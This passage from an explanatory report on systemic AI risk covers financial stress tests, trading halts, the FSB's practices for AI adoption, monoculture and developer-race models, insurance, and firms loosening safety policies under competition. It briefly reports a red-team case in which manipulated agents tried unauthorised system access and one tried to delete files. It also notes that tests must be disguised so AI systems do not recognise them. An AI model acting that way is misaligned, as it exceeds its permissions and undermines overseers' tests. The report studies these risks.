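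The letter contained no results from any of this. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs has published two scenarios of AI-enabled cyber-attacks that firms can use to test themselves. Breeden also rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". The amount of work she lists supports her, but the committee's complaint still has merit, because banks can't prepare for a weakness the Bank has found until the Bank publishes it.

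### What such tests can miss

In an ordinary exercise, firms predict what they would do in a crisis, but they may act differently in a real one. With AI, the authority could instead give the scenario to the system itself. The authority would need to run each scenario many times and disguise it so that the system doesn't recognise it as a test.

A test's results can also be out of date by the time the authority publishes them. The Bank's first exercise took about a year and a half. In that time an investment firm might replace its model several times, and the latest one may respond to the same news by buying. For AI, smaller tests run every few months on current models would probably be more useful than one large exercise.

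Some firms, such as hedge funds in other countries, can trade British government bonds without answering the Bank's questions. If three of the ten firms in the example were like this, the Bank would calculate a k of 0.56 and predict a fall of 9.1% instead of 20%.

The authority can miss a danger because nobody thought of it. The Microsoft outage in November 2026 happened only because three conditions coincided, and few people writing a scenario in October would have combined them. It helps to start from a failure, such as "no bank can make payments for a day", and ask what could cause it.

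### Simulated investors and runs

A run is a rush to withdraw money before others do. Runs are useful to simulate because investors can each act reasonably and together cause a disaster for them all.

Suppose 100 investors have each put £1 into a fund. Anyone who leaves today gets the £1 back. Those who stay share whatever is left in a month, after it has grown by 5%. To pay those who leave, the fund has to sell assets in a hurry at 80% of their value, so each £1 withdrawn uses up £1.25 of assets. If n investors leave:

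Payment to each investor who stays = £1.05 × (100 − 1.25n) / (100 − n)

If nobody leaves, staying pays £1.05. If 16 leave, it pays £1, and if more than 16 leave, it pays less than leaving. An investor who expects more than 16 others to leave should therefore leave too, even if the fund's assets are sound.

Suppose 40 of the investors follow AI systems, and each system has a 10% chance of misreading some piece of news and withdrawing. If all 40 follow one system, the chance of starting a run is 10%. If they divide equally among eight systems that err independently, at least four systems have to err together to push withdrawals past 16, which has about a 0.5% chance of happening. But if the news is false and deceives all eight, the chance is the same as with one system.

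Supervisors also need to know what kind of AI a fund uses. In simulations by Anand and colleagues (2026), one type of AI was prone to runs, and language models were less so. This does not show that language models are safe in general, since a different false signal can move them all the same way, as it did in the market that Ross and colleagues simulated.

All of these are models, not observations of real markets. The builder decides what the agents can see, how much they hold and whether they can wait, and small changes to those choices can produce or prevent a run. Real investors also have contracts, bosses and regulators. Simulations are best for finding which features make a run more likely, so that supervisors know what to look for in real firms. They are a poor basis for estimating how often runs will happen.

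Breeden's letter mentions one possible remedy, designing trading agents' goals to take account of public policy aims. For example, an agent might lose points for selling heavily into a falling market. This could work if every firm adopted it, but a firm that ignored it would sell before the others and lose less. Supervisors could more easily ask firms to use different news sources or to spread large sales over several hours. These measures also cost the firm something, though less.

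### Trading halts

A halt interrupts a chain reaction without anyone having to predict its cause. At most times of day, a 7% fall in the main share index stops trading on American stock exchanges for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. In the example of ten firms, the first two rounds of selling lower the price by 4% and then 3.2%. A halt at 7% would stop the selling after the second round, before the price fell the full 20%.

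The Flash Crash of May 2010 provides some evidence that even a very short trading halt can help. An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. The halt gave buyers' systems time to return, though it was too short for most people to think.

China had the opposite experience in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a market closure after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Many analysts think investors rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from trading. The two limits were also so close that the market could quickly fall from one to the other.

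A halt for AI traders would need to give people time to check the information their systems are using. If the systems restart with the same false news and the same rules, they will keep selling. It would make sense to also require each firm to confirm, before it trades again, that a person has looked at what its system was doing.

The proposals by Cecchetti and colleagues in a study for the European Systemic Risk Board include improving trading halts, adjusting how much capital and easily sold assets banks must hold, labelling financial products that use AI, and making AI's suppliers and users bear part of the losses they cause. The labels would help investors who want to avoid AI but would do little about herding, because an investor can't tell from a label how many others rely on the same model. Requiring more capital is more promising because it helps a bank survive losses whatever their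 cause.

The European Central Bank has been more cautious. In its *Financial Stability Review* of May 2024, it argued that systemic risk would depend on how widely firms adopted AI and how concentrated the suppliers were. It left new rules for later, in case the existing ones proved inadequate.

### Twelve practices for financial firms

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has addressed the problem by focusing on organizations that deploy AI. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposed 12 practices in June, and the final version followed on 15 October.

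| Practice | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction | Have the board align AI use with its strategy and appetite for risk |
| 2. Accountability | Decide who is responsible for what |
| 3. Risk management | Keep records of AI use and include AI in existing risk controls |
| 4. Adaptability | Update skills and controls as AI changes |
| 5. Risk assessment | Assess how important and how risky each use is, before and after launch |
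| 6. Selection | Choose models that suit the task and its risks |
| 7. Data | Keep data accurate, complete and secure |
| 8. Explainability | Understand how far anyone can explain the outputs, and add controls where they can't |
| 9. Performance | Test and monitor each use |
| 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to the system's risk and autonomy |
| 11. Cybersecurity | Include AI in security tests and share relevant information |
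| 12. Suppliers | Manage dependence on outside AI providers, including concentration and continuity |

Most of these measures would improve a bank even if it had no competitors. The last two do the most to address failures shared across firms. Under the twelfth, the consultation draft would have firms record their exposure to AI suppliers and to those suppliers' own suppliers, and prepare an exit, such as a second provider or manual work. The draft would also have firms explore joint scenario tests with AI providers. If a supplier won't disclose enough, the firm should add its own tests, restrict the model to less important uses or decide against buying it.

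The draft notes that a supplier may change the model underneath a product without giving banks adequate notice, and that the documents developers publish about their models rarely explain how to use them safely inside a bank. It describes large banks that now require notice of changes in their contracts and check suppliers' release notes for AI features nobody approved. These practices are useful, but they leave the weaker party responsible for detecting changes. A small bank is much less likely to get such a clause from a large developer.

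The final version is stricter about AI agents. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says firms should now set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. A bank might let an agent issue refunds up to €200 and require approval for larger ones. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and instead warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may expect it to hesitate before doing something absurd. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case in the final report in which testers at a life insurer manipulated agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete files.

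A limit on each transaction does not limit the total. If a shared fault makes agents at 50 banks each issue 1,000 wrong refunds of €150, no refund reaches the trigger and the loss is €7.5 million. Firms could add a second trigger on the number of actions per hour, which would stop the refunds earlier.

The FSB's practices are voluntary. GFMA (2026), a trade body for large banks and investment firms, broadly agreed with the FSB about the risks but did not want the practices to become prescriptive rules. This objection is reasonable because a detailed rule written for the agents of 2026 could soon require the wrong controls. But voluntary practices are least effective when a firm bears the cost and its competitors get the benefit, as with most measures against shared failure. Orrick (2026), a law firm, notes that the FSB did not develop the draft to address the risks of frontier models, although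 some of the practices would help with them.

A compromise would be to let firms choose their own controls but make reporting compulsory. Supervisors need every firm's list of AI suppliers in the same format to combine the lists. They don't need every firm to use the same committee structure, and if all firms in a sector follow identical controls, they may all miss the same faults.

### What would transfer outside finance

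Health care is the closest match because hospitals provide a service that can't stop, many depend on the same software, and public bodies already inspect them. A health regulator could require each hospital to list the AI systems that support urgent care, then identify the suppliers whose failure would affect, say, a quarter of a region's emergency patients. It could test the hospitals by turning off a shared system at several of them at once on a quiet day, with staff ready to turn it back on. This could reveal whether they all plan to send patients to the same neighbouring hospital, which testing them one at a time would miss.

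Bank regulators' powers are harder to transfer to health care. A bank regulator can demand data from every bank within days, but health care often divides responsibility between hospital inspectors, medical-device regulators and local authorities. One of them would need a clear legal right to collect data from all hospitals and question the suppliers. Hospitals also have no equivalent of a trading halt, because patients keep arriving.

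Hiring needs a different kind of oversight because an outage does little harm there. The danger is that employers all misjudge the same applicant in the same way, as in the labour market that Kim and colleagues simulated. Inspecting the supplier's data centres would not reveal this. An auditor could instead send the same realistic applications to several employers, count the applicants they all reject, and compare that with the number whom a panel of trained human recruiters would all reject.

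Governments have an advantage over every other sector because they can impose conditions as a customer. A finance ministry could refuse to approve a department's AI contract until the department has entered the model, version and cloud in a central register. It could also cap the share of benefit decisions or tax checks that depend on one model. But the government would be both user and supervisor, and ministers may not welcome a report that their own system failed. An independent auditor should therefore hold the register.

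A version of the trading halt would work well for government decisions. If a system that normally stops 2% of benefit payments suddenly stops 6%, software could suspend new refusals and keep paying existing claimants until someone has checked. With 100,000 decisions a week and an average payment of £100, paying everyone the system would have refused during a one-week check would cost at most £600,000, some of which would go to people entitled to it. The same rule would be dangerous for a system that approves medicines, where the safe response to doubt is to wait. Each sector has to decide in advance whether its systems should continue or wait, because there will be no time to discuss it once a shared fault occurs.

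## Why competing firms may adopt too few safeguards

Most of the practices described so far require the firm that adopts them to spend time or money, while much of the benefit goes to other firms' customers and to the public. Competition makes this worse by pushing developers to release new models before their rivals do and deployers to choose the leading model, which is often the one their competitors use. These two pressures need different remedies, since a rule that slowed every release would not lead banks to choose different suppliers.

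### Why deployers choose the same model

Deployers can all end up worse off even when each has a good reason to buy the same model as everyone else. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model of hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the applicants, or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells the same one to everyone. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

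Suppose three people apply, one outstanding and two ordinary. A correct ranking puts the outstanding applicant first, and an incorrect one puts her last. Each firm's recruiter ranks correctly half the time, independently of the other firm's recruiter, and the algorithm ranks correctly 70% of the time.

| What the firms use | Chance that a given firm hires her | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
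| Both use their own recruiters | 37.5% each | 75% |
| One uses the algorithm, the other a recruiter | 52.5% with the algorithm, 32.5% with the recruiter | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% each | 70% |

If its rival uses a recruiter, a firm that switches to the algorithm raises its chance of hiring the applicant from 37.5% to 52.5%. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises its chance from 32.5% to 35%. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and each ends up with a 35% chance instead of the 37.5% it had when both used recruiters. Their chances fall because firms sharing an algorithm miss the same applicant, whereas a firm with its own recruiter often finds an applicant the other missed. The best overall arrangement is for only one firm to use the algorithm, but it would not last because the other firm would also gain by switching.

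Even without an outage or attack, two competing firms may both choose a hiring algorithm that is more accurate than their recruiters, though they would hire better people without it. A theorem establishes that such an algorithm exists, however good the recruiters are, if two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must be better, on average, than the second choice on that list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

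Sharing an algorithm does worse than using separate recruiters only if the algorithm isn't much more accurate than they are. In the example, sharing it would be better if it were right 80% of the time. The losses can also be small. In one case that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated, the loss was about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average hire was worth 0.551 instead of 0.552 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference no employer would notice. They also found cases in which sharing a ranking makes no difference or even helps.

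*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, for any number of firms and rankings, the best possible set of hires is worth at most twice what the firms get when each has settled on its own best choice. This limit holds if every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If rankings are systematically biased, the limit weakens and can disappear.

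They call the answer "rather reassuring", and it is somewhat reassuring about hiring quality. But a sector could achieve only 60% of the possible quality and still be within the limit. The measure also counts only the people whom firms hire. It leaves out the harm to an applicant whom every firm rejects for the same mistaken reason, and the harm when a shared system fails.

In finance, career concerns may make the leading model more attractive to managers. A fund manager who loses money with the same tool as everyone else can explain the loss more easily than one who chose an unusual tool. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which a gradual rise in career pressure can suddenly shift a market from a mixture of methods to nearly everyone using the same one. Going back is harder because people's judgement gets worse while they rely on AI.

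A study of American investment managers' filings from 2013 to 2024 estimates that this mechanism makes extreme losses 18–54% larger. The estimate is uncertain because the study infers the spread of AI partly from how similar portfolios have become, and portfolios can converge for other reasons, such as the popularity of index funds.

### A game between two developers

A game with invented numbers illustrates the pressure to release quickly. Two developers have each finished a new model and must decide whether to stage the release or rush it. Staging costs a developer 2. A developer that rushes while its rival stages takes business worth 3 from the rival. Each developer that rushes also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a failure that costs society 100. Each developer bears 15 of that cost, whoever caused the failure, and outsiders bear the other 70.

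| | Rival stages | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stages** | −2 | −6.5 |
| **Firm rushes** | 1.5 | −3 |

The table gives the firm's own result. A firm that rushes alone, for example, gains 3 in business and loses an average of 1.5 to the added risk. Its rival pays 2 for staging, loses 3 in business and loses the same average of 1.5 to the added risk, for a total of −6.5.

Rushing is better by 3.5 whatever the rival does:

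Gain from rushing = cost of staging + business won or kept − added risk × the firm's own loss

With these numbers, the gain is 2 + 3 − (0.1 × 15) = 3.5. Both firms therefore rush and lose 3 each, although they would have lost only 2 each if both had staged. The expected harm from failures is now 20, of which outsiders bear 14. The firms could have avoided all of it by spending a total of 4 on staging, but the harm to outsiders is an externality, so it doesn't affect either firm's decision.

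Firms will choose not to rush if the penalty for rushing is above 3.5. The penalty must be higher if some firms escape it. For example, it must be above 7 if a regulator catches only half of the firms that rush.

Liability can also reverse the choice, but only if it raises each firm's own loss from a failure from 15 to more than 50. Above 50, the added risk costs the firm more than the 5 it gains by saving on staging and winning business. If each firm lost more than 50, together they would pay more than the whole cost of the failure. A court could avoid this by charging only the firm whose release caused the failure, though that firm would still have to pay more than 50.

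Courts may find it difficult to hold developers liable for the harm they cause. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that some harms from AI are too diffuse to attribute to any one company, and that others could exceed what a company or its insurer can pay. A developer with $20 million in assets, for example, has little reason to care whether it would owe $50 million or $500 million.

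The firms may restrain themselves if they expect to face the same choice many times. Suppose each firm stages its releases until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. The first firm to rush gains 3.5 in that round but gets 1 less in every round after it. Staging is therefore worthwhile if each round counts for at least 78% as much as the one before. This works only if each firm can see what the other did and both expect to stay in business. The threat of retaliation would not deter a firm that hopes to win the whole market with one release, because it expects no later rounds.

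### Rivals, information and the size of the lead

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the extreme case in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

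If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en). If every team knows every team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, cutting safety just enough to stop that team from trying to overtake it. Safety levels are capped at 1 in both cases. With e = 1, the chance of disaster is 10% if the lead is 0.9 and 80% if it is 0.2.

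The table gives the average chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In these cases, more teams and more enmity between them raise the danger, as does more information about the teams' capabilities, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. However, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that has no need to take risks.

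A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, qualifies the result about information. Teams that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while teams that learn they are close may take fewer precautions. The effect of publishing test scores would therefore depend on the scores. The paper also finds that races are generally more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

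Newer work mostly agrees with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of the number of rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to devote a larger share to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers are one of the policies that can help under some conditions.

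Mergers between AI developers might slow the race to release models, but they would also leave deployers with fewer models to choose from, so a fault in one model would affect more deployers. A regulator concerned about both racing and shared faults would do better to change the rewards for speed than to reduce the number of developers.

Firms may also have a stronger incentive to release AI systems before testing them when their systems are similar. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose whether to release a system now or test it first and release it later. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market. This advantage is worth most if both systems turn out to be safe, because a firm whose own system is unsafe has no safe product to sell, and a firm whose rival's system is unsafe has no competitor to beat. If one of two similar systems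 is safe, the other is more likely to be safe too, which strengthens the incentive to release first. Common training data and methods may therefore encourage early release as well as make the systems' errors more alike.

Competition can also make firms too slow to release. If one firm's release would reveal whether both systems are safe, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. This is more likely when private testing is unreliable. Choi and colleagues also find that making a firm pay for all the harm it causes can make it too cautious, because it doesn't collect all the benefit. If customers gain €3 for every €1 of the firm's profit, the firm's incentives match society's when it bears a quarter of the harm. The two-firm game leaves out what customers gain from an earlier release, so it probably overstates how much liability is desirable. Even if liability is reduced to match the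 firms' share of the benefit, competition can still push each firm to release too early, because this rule aligns only their joint interests with society's.

### Firms that copy what works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of firms that tend to copy whichever strategies earn more, since real companies don't solve equations before each release. Safe firms pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe firms move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. A third group starts safe and then copies its rival's last choice.

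When firms are in a short race for a large prize and unsafe firms move 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on how likely an unsafe firm is to have a setback that makes it lose everything. If the chance is above 78%, firms learn to be safe without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, all firms would be better off if they were all safe, but unsafe firms win and others copy them. Below 33%, firms do better if they are all unsafe, because the gain from finishing faster outweighs the risk of losing everything.

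Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the middle range and can do harm below it. This conclusion depends on whose welfare counts, because they average the benefits over the racing firms, and their results hold if those firms share the setback. If outsiders bear most of the harm, as in the two-firm game, the range in which speed is worth the risk narrows. In a long race, where firms earn most of their money along the way, safe behaviour spreads more easily, and firms can even be more cautious than is best for them.

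*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) has since tested some of this on people. It paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

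Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the opponent's last move. In an analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although the evidence for this is weaker. These analyses were not planned in advance, and setbacks in the game hurt only the player who took the risk. People playing for small sums also may not behave like companies with boards and lawyers. Still, the result suggests that if one developer visibly cuts corners, others could follow even if nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

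*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that most of these models assume a winner-takes-all race and that they leave out the social setting in which companies work. A developer whose rival releases a better AI system usually loses only some of its customers, and can release its own a couple of months later. The models are useful for working out which conditions make corner-cutting more tempting, but much less useful for predicting how often it will happen.

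### When rivals can slow down together

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

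Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race and by 10% if they keep pace with safety research. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth a year, so pacing is better for both once the effective risk of disaster from racing is above about 10% a year. Whether they actually slow down depends on the risk. At low risk, they race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the firms may race because each expects the other to. At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at full speed is not.

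This is more hopeful than the one-round game because it needs no regulator. But firms in this model care only about their own profits, and with these numbers they would knowingly accept a risk of almost 10% a year. The public, who would be harmed by a disaster without sharing in the profits, might reasonably object to a risk one-tenth as large.

Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's strength is dangerous when teams can't react, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that seeing a rival's conduct helps when teams can. A rule that required developers to disclose whether they had completed a safety test, but not to publish the model's capability scores, could show rivals some of each other's conduct without revealing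 much about their strength.

Even prompt information has drawbacks. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which a firm that stops developing can't start again. Slow news makes stopping risky, because the rival may carry on for a long time before noticing that the firm has stopped. Faster news lowers this risk, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop first. If the firms have too little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

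*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The disagreement is largely about whether holding back makes a firm safer. In the two-firm game, each firm that rushes adds to the risk, so a large enough loss deters it. If one rushing firm were enough to cause the whole risk, a firm that expected its rival to rush would lose business by staging and be no safer. Many ordinary product failures are closer to the first case, because a developer that tests its own update prevents faults in it whatever its rivals do.

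Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI at the time, identified five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. Each corresponds to a feature of the two-firm game.

| Condition | Meaning in the game | Something that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm expects the other to stage | Outside checks on how firms release models |
| Shared upside | Both do better when both stage | Joint safety research that makes staging cheaper |
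| Low exposure | A firm that stages alone loses little | Public contracts reserved for firms that stage |
| Low advantage | A firm that rushes alone gains little | Customers who wait for test results before switching |
| Shared downside | Both suffer if both rush | Liability for failures |

The examples in the last column illustrate the paper's strategies, which are more general: correcting false beliefs about AI development, working together on research, opening development to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet higher standards. Firms can cooperate in these ways and still compete. For example, they can agree on a minimum testing period while competing on price and quality, although competition authorities would want to be sure the agreement went no further.

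### Where competition favours safeguards

Drug companies also profit from being first, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make these companies pay for much of the harm they cause. AI developers face some of the same forces. They can also benefit from going second, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

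Business customers care about reliability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. A developer that could reassure them could sell more. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has also created strong incentives to build better tools to make models behave as intended. This is plausible for faults that customers can see, such as an assistant that ignores instructions.

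Modest changes to the two-firm game can reverse its result. Suppose software runs most of the checks, so staging costs 0.5 instead of 2. Suppose also that cautious customers are slower to switch, so rushing wins only 2 worth of business, and that an incident drives customers away, doubling the firm's own loss to 30. The gain from rushing is now 0.5 + 2 − 3 = −0.5, so both firms stage without any law or agreement. Some safeguards, such as a tested way to restore the previous version, cost so little compared with a long outage that a sensible firm would adopt them even if it had no competitor.

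Reputation gives firms much less incentive to prevent shared failures than individual ones. Travellers can switch airlines when one airline's AI booking system fails, but if every airline's system fails in the same hour, none of them looks worse than its rivals. Customers also can't reward variety they can't observe. A hospital, for example, can't tell from its own records whether other hospitals' models make the same mistakes. Even if it could, it would have little reason to pay extra for a model that makes different mistakes, since most of the benefit would go to patients elsewhere. Competition is therefore likely to provide too little variety, even in markets where it makes each product more reliable.

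### Why insurers struggle with shared failures

Insurance might correct some of this, but only if its price depends on a firm's safeguards. An insurer could charge less to a developer that stages its releases, or to a deployer with a tested backup. In the original two-firm game, insurance that covered a firm's loss of 15 for a flat fee would remove the firm's only reason for caution and raise its gain from rushing from 3.5 to 5. A fee that rose by the full 1.5 for a rushed release would only restore the incentive the firm had without insurance.

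Insurance discourages rushed releases more when the law requires firms to carry cover for more than their assets are worth. If a developer with assets of 20 had to carry cover for 60, and its insurer could check how it released models, rushing a release would add 6 to its premium, more than the 5 it would gain.

This depends on insurers being willing to offer the cover, and their business relies on claims being mostly unrelated. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs €1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about €100 million a year and very rarely more than €130 million. If all the clients use one model and its faults cause every failure, the average payout is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and €10 billion about once a century. Premiums of €130 million a year would take about 77 years to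 add up to €10 billion.

A single claim of €300 million is much easier to handle. The policy limits the payout, the other 9,999 clients still pay premiums, and reinsurers, which insure insurers, can take part of the loss. When one model fails everywhere, reinsurers may face claims from many other insurers at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar warning from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon. He said insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one client, but can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that affects many clients at once.

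Many insurance policies don't yet say whether they cover AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls this silent coverage and finds that it accounts for most of insurers' exposure to AI agents. A firm whose AI agent gives a client disastrous advice might claim under its professional liability policy, even though neither the firm nor the insurer thought about AI when they signed it. Insurers haven't charged for this risk, so the policy gives the firm no reason to reduce it.

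Some insurers are now removing the uncertainty by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own exclusion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the developers whose models their clients use, because the industry can't currently insure them. This would protect insurers from a year of extreme losses, but it would leave deployers without cover for the failures they are least able to prevent.

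Other insurers are selling policies written for AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Munich Re has insured companies against declines in model performance over time since 2018. Armilla, which launched its product in April 2025 with backing from the Lloyd's market, emphasises fabricated answers and wider AI liability. Coalition covers the response to deepfakes, and Apollo ibott focuses on autonomous systems such as driverless cars. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, so it can't show which claims they would pay. Leung and colleagues identify dependence on a few models as the clearest new problem for insurers among the risks they compared.

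*Underwriting the Agent Economy* forecasts that businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI insurance by 2030 if insurers share data and standards. Its lead author works for a company that sells such insurance, so the forecast calls for some caution. For the largest losses, the report suggests other arrangements. Developers could form a mutual, an insurer that its members own, which would give each a reason to check the others' safeguards. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Governments could cover losses above a certain level, as the United States did for terrorism after insurers withdrew following the attacks of 11 September 2001.

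A government guarantee would keep insurance available after a disaster, but it could also weaken the incentive to prevent one. If taxpayers covered every loss above €1 billion for free, insurers would have no reason to care whether a shared fault cost €2 billion or €20 billion. A fee that rose with the number of policyholders relying on the same model would reduce this problem. Private insurers could add a similar charge to their premiums. An insurer with 10,000 clients is one of the few private companies that would lose money directly because its clients all chose the same supplier, so it has a reason to charge for that choice even when no client has a reason to avoid it.

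## What companies have done under competitive pressure

In the race models, a developer cuts back its safeguards when a rival gains ground, and is less likely to do so if a law binds both. Researchers can test this by looking for developers that loosened their rules after a rival's release, comparing developers with one another, and checking whether conduct changed after a law took effect. The results are hard to interpret because outsiders rarely see why a company made a decision. Suppose a developer tests one AI model for ten weeks and, after a rival's launch, tests the next for four. It may have rushed, or it may have automated the slowest tests. A list of the tests it dropped, or an internal message about the rival's launch, would be much stronger evidence than the number of weeks.

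### Promises that depend on rivals

Many developers publish a safety framework, which lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will apply if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such measures are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its framework at any time.

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to first confirm rigorously that this has happened. The company may then lower its safeguards in that area only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

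If every developer had this clause, all of them could lower their safeguards almost to the level of the weakest developer's, but no further. The condition about overall risk offers less protection than it seems to, because each company assesses only its own change. If five companies each add 2% to the risk and consider that negligible, together they add 10%.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar clause in a footnote, which said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation. Under the stricter main text, if a model in training became as capable as one that required stronger security, Anthropic would pause the training until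 that security was in place.

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Companies rarely name their rivals as a reason for relaxing a safety rule, so this is some of the clearest evidence for the theory. However, Anthropic was not reacting to a particular release. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes the danger that one developer will pause while others carry on without strong safeguards, and acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

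The old rule had also become hard to apply. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The old policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed any threshold it could not rule out. The company might therefore have wanted a more flexible rule even without competitors, although competition made the strict rule harder to keep.

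The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix adds promises that depend on what competitors do. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
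|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it does |
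| It has strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the case that the race models suggest is most dangerous. If four competitors were level with Anthropic and only three had excellent safeguards, Anthropic would have no duty to wait. It says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover.

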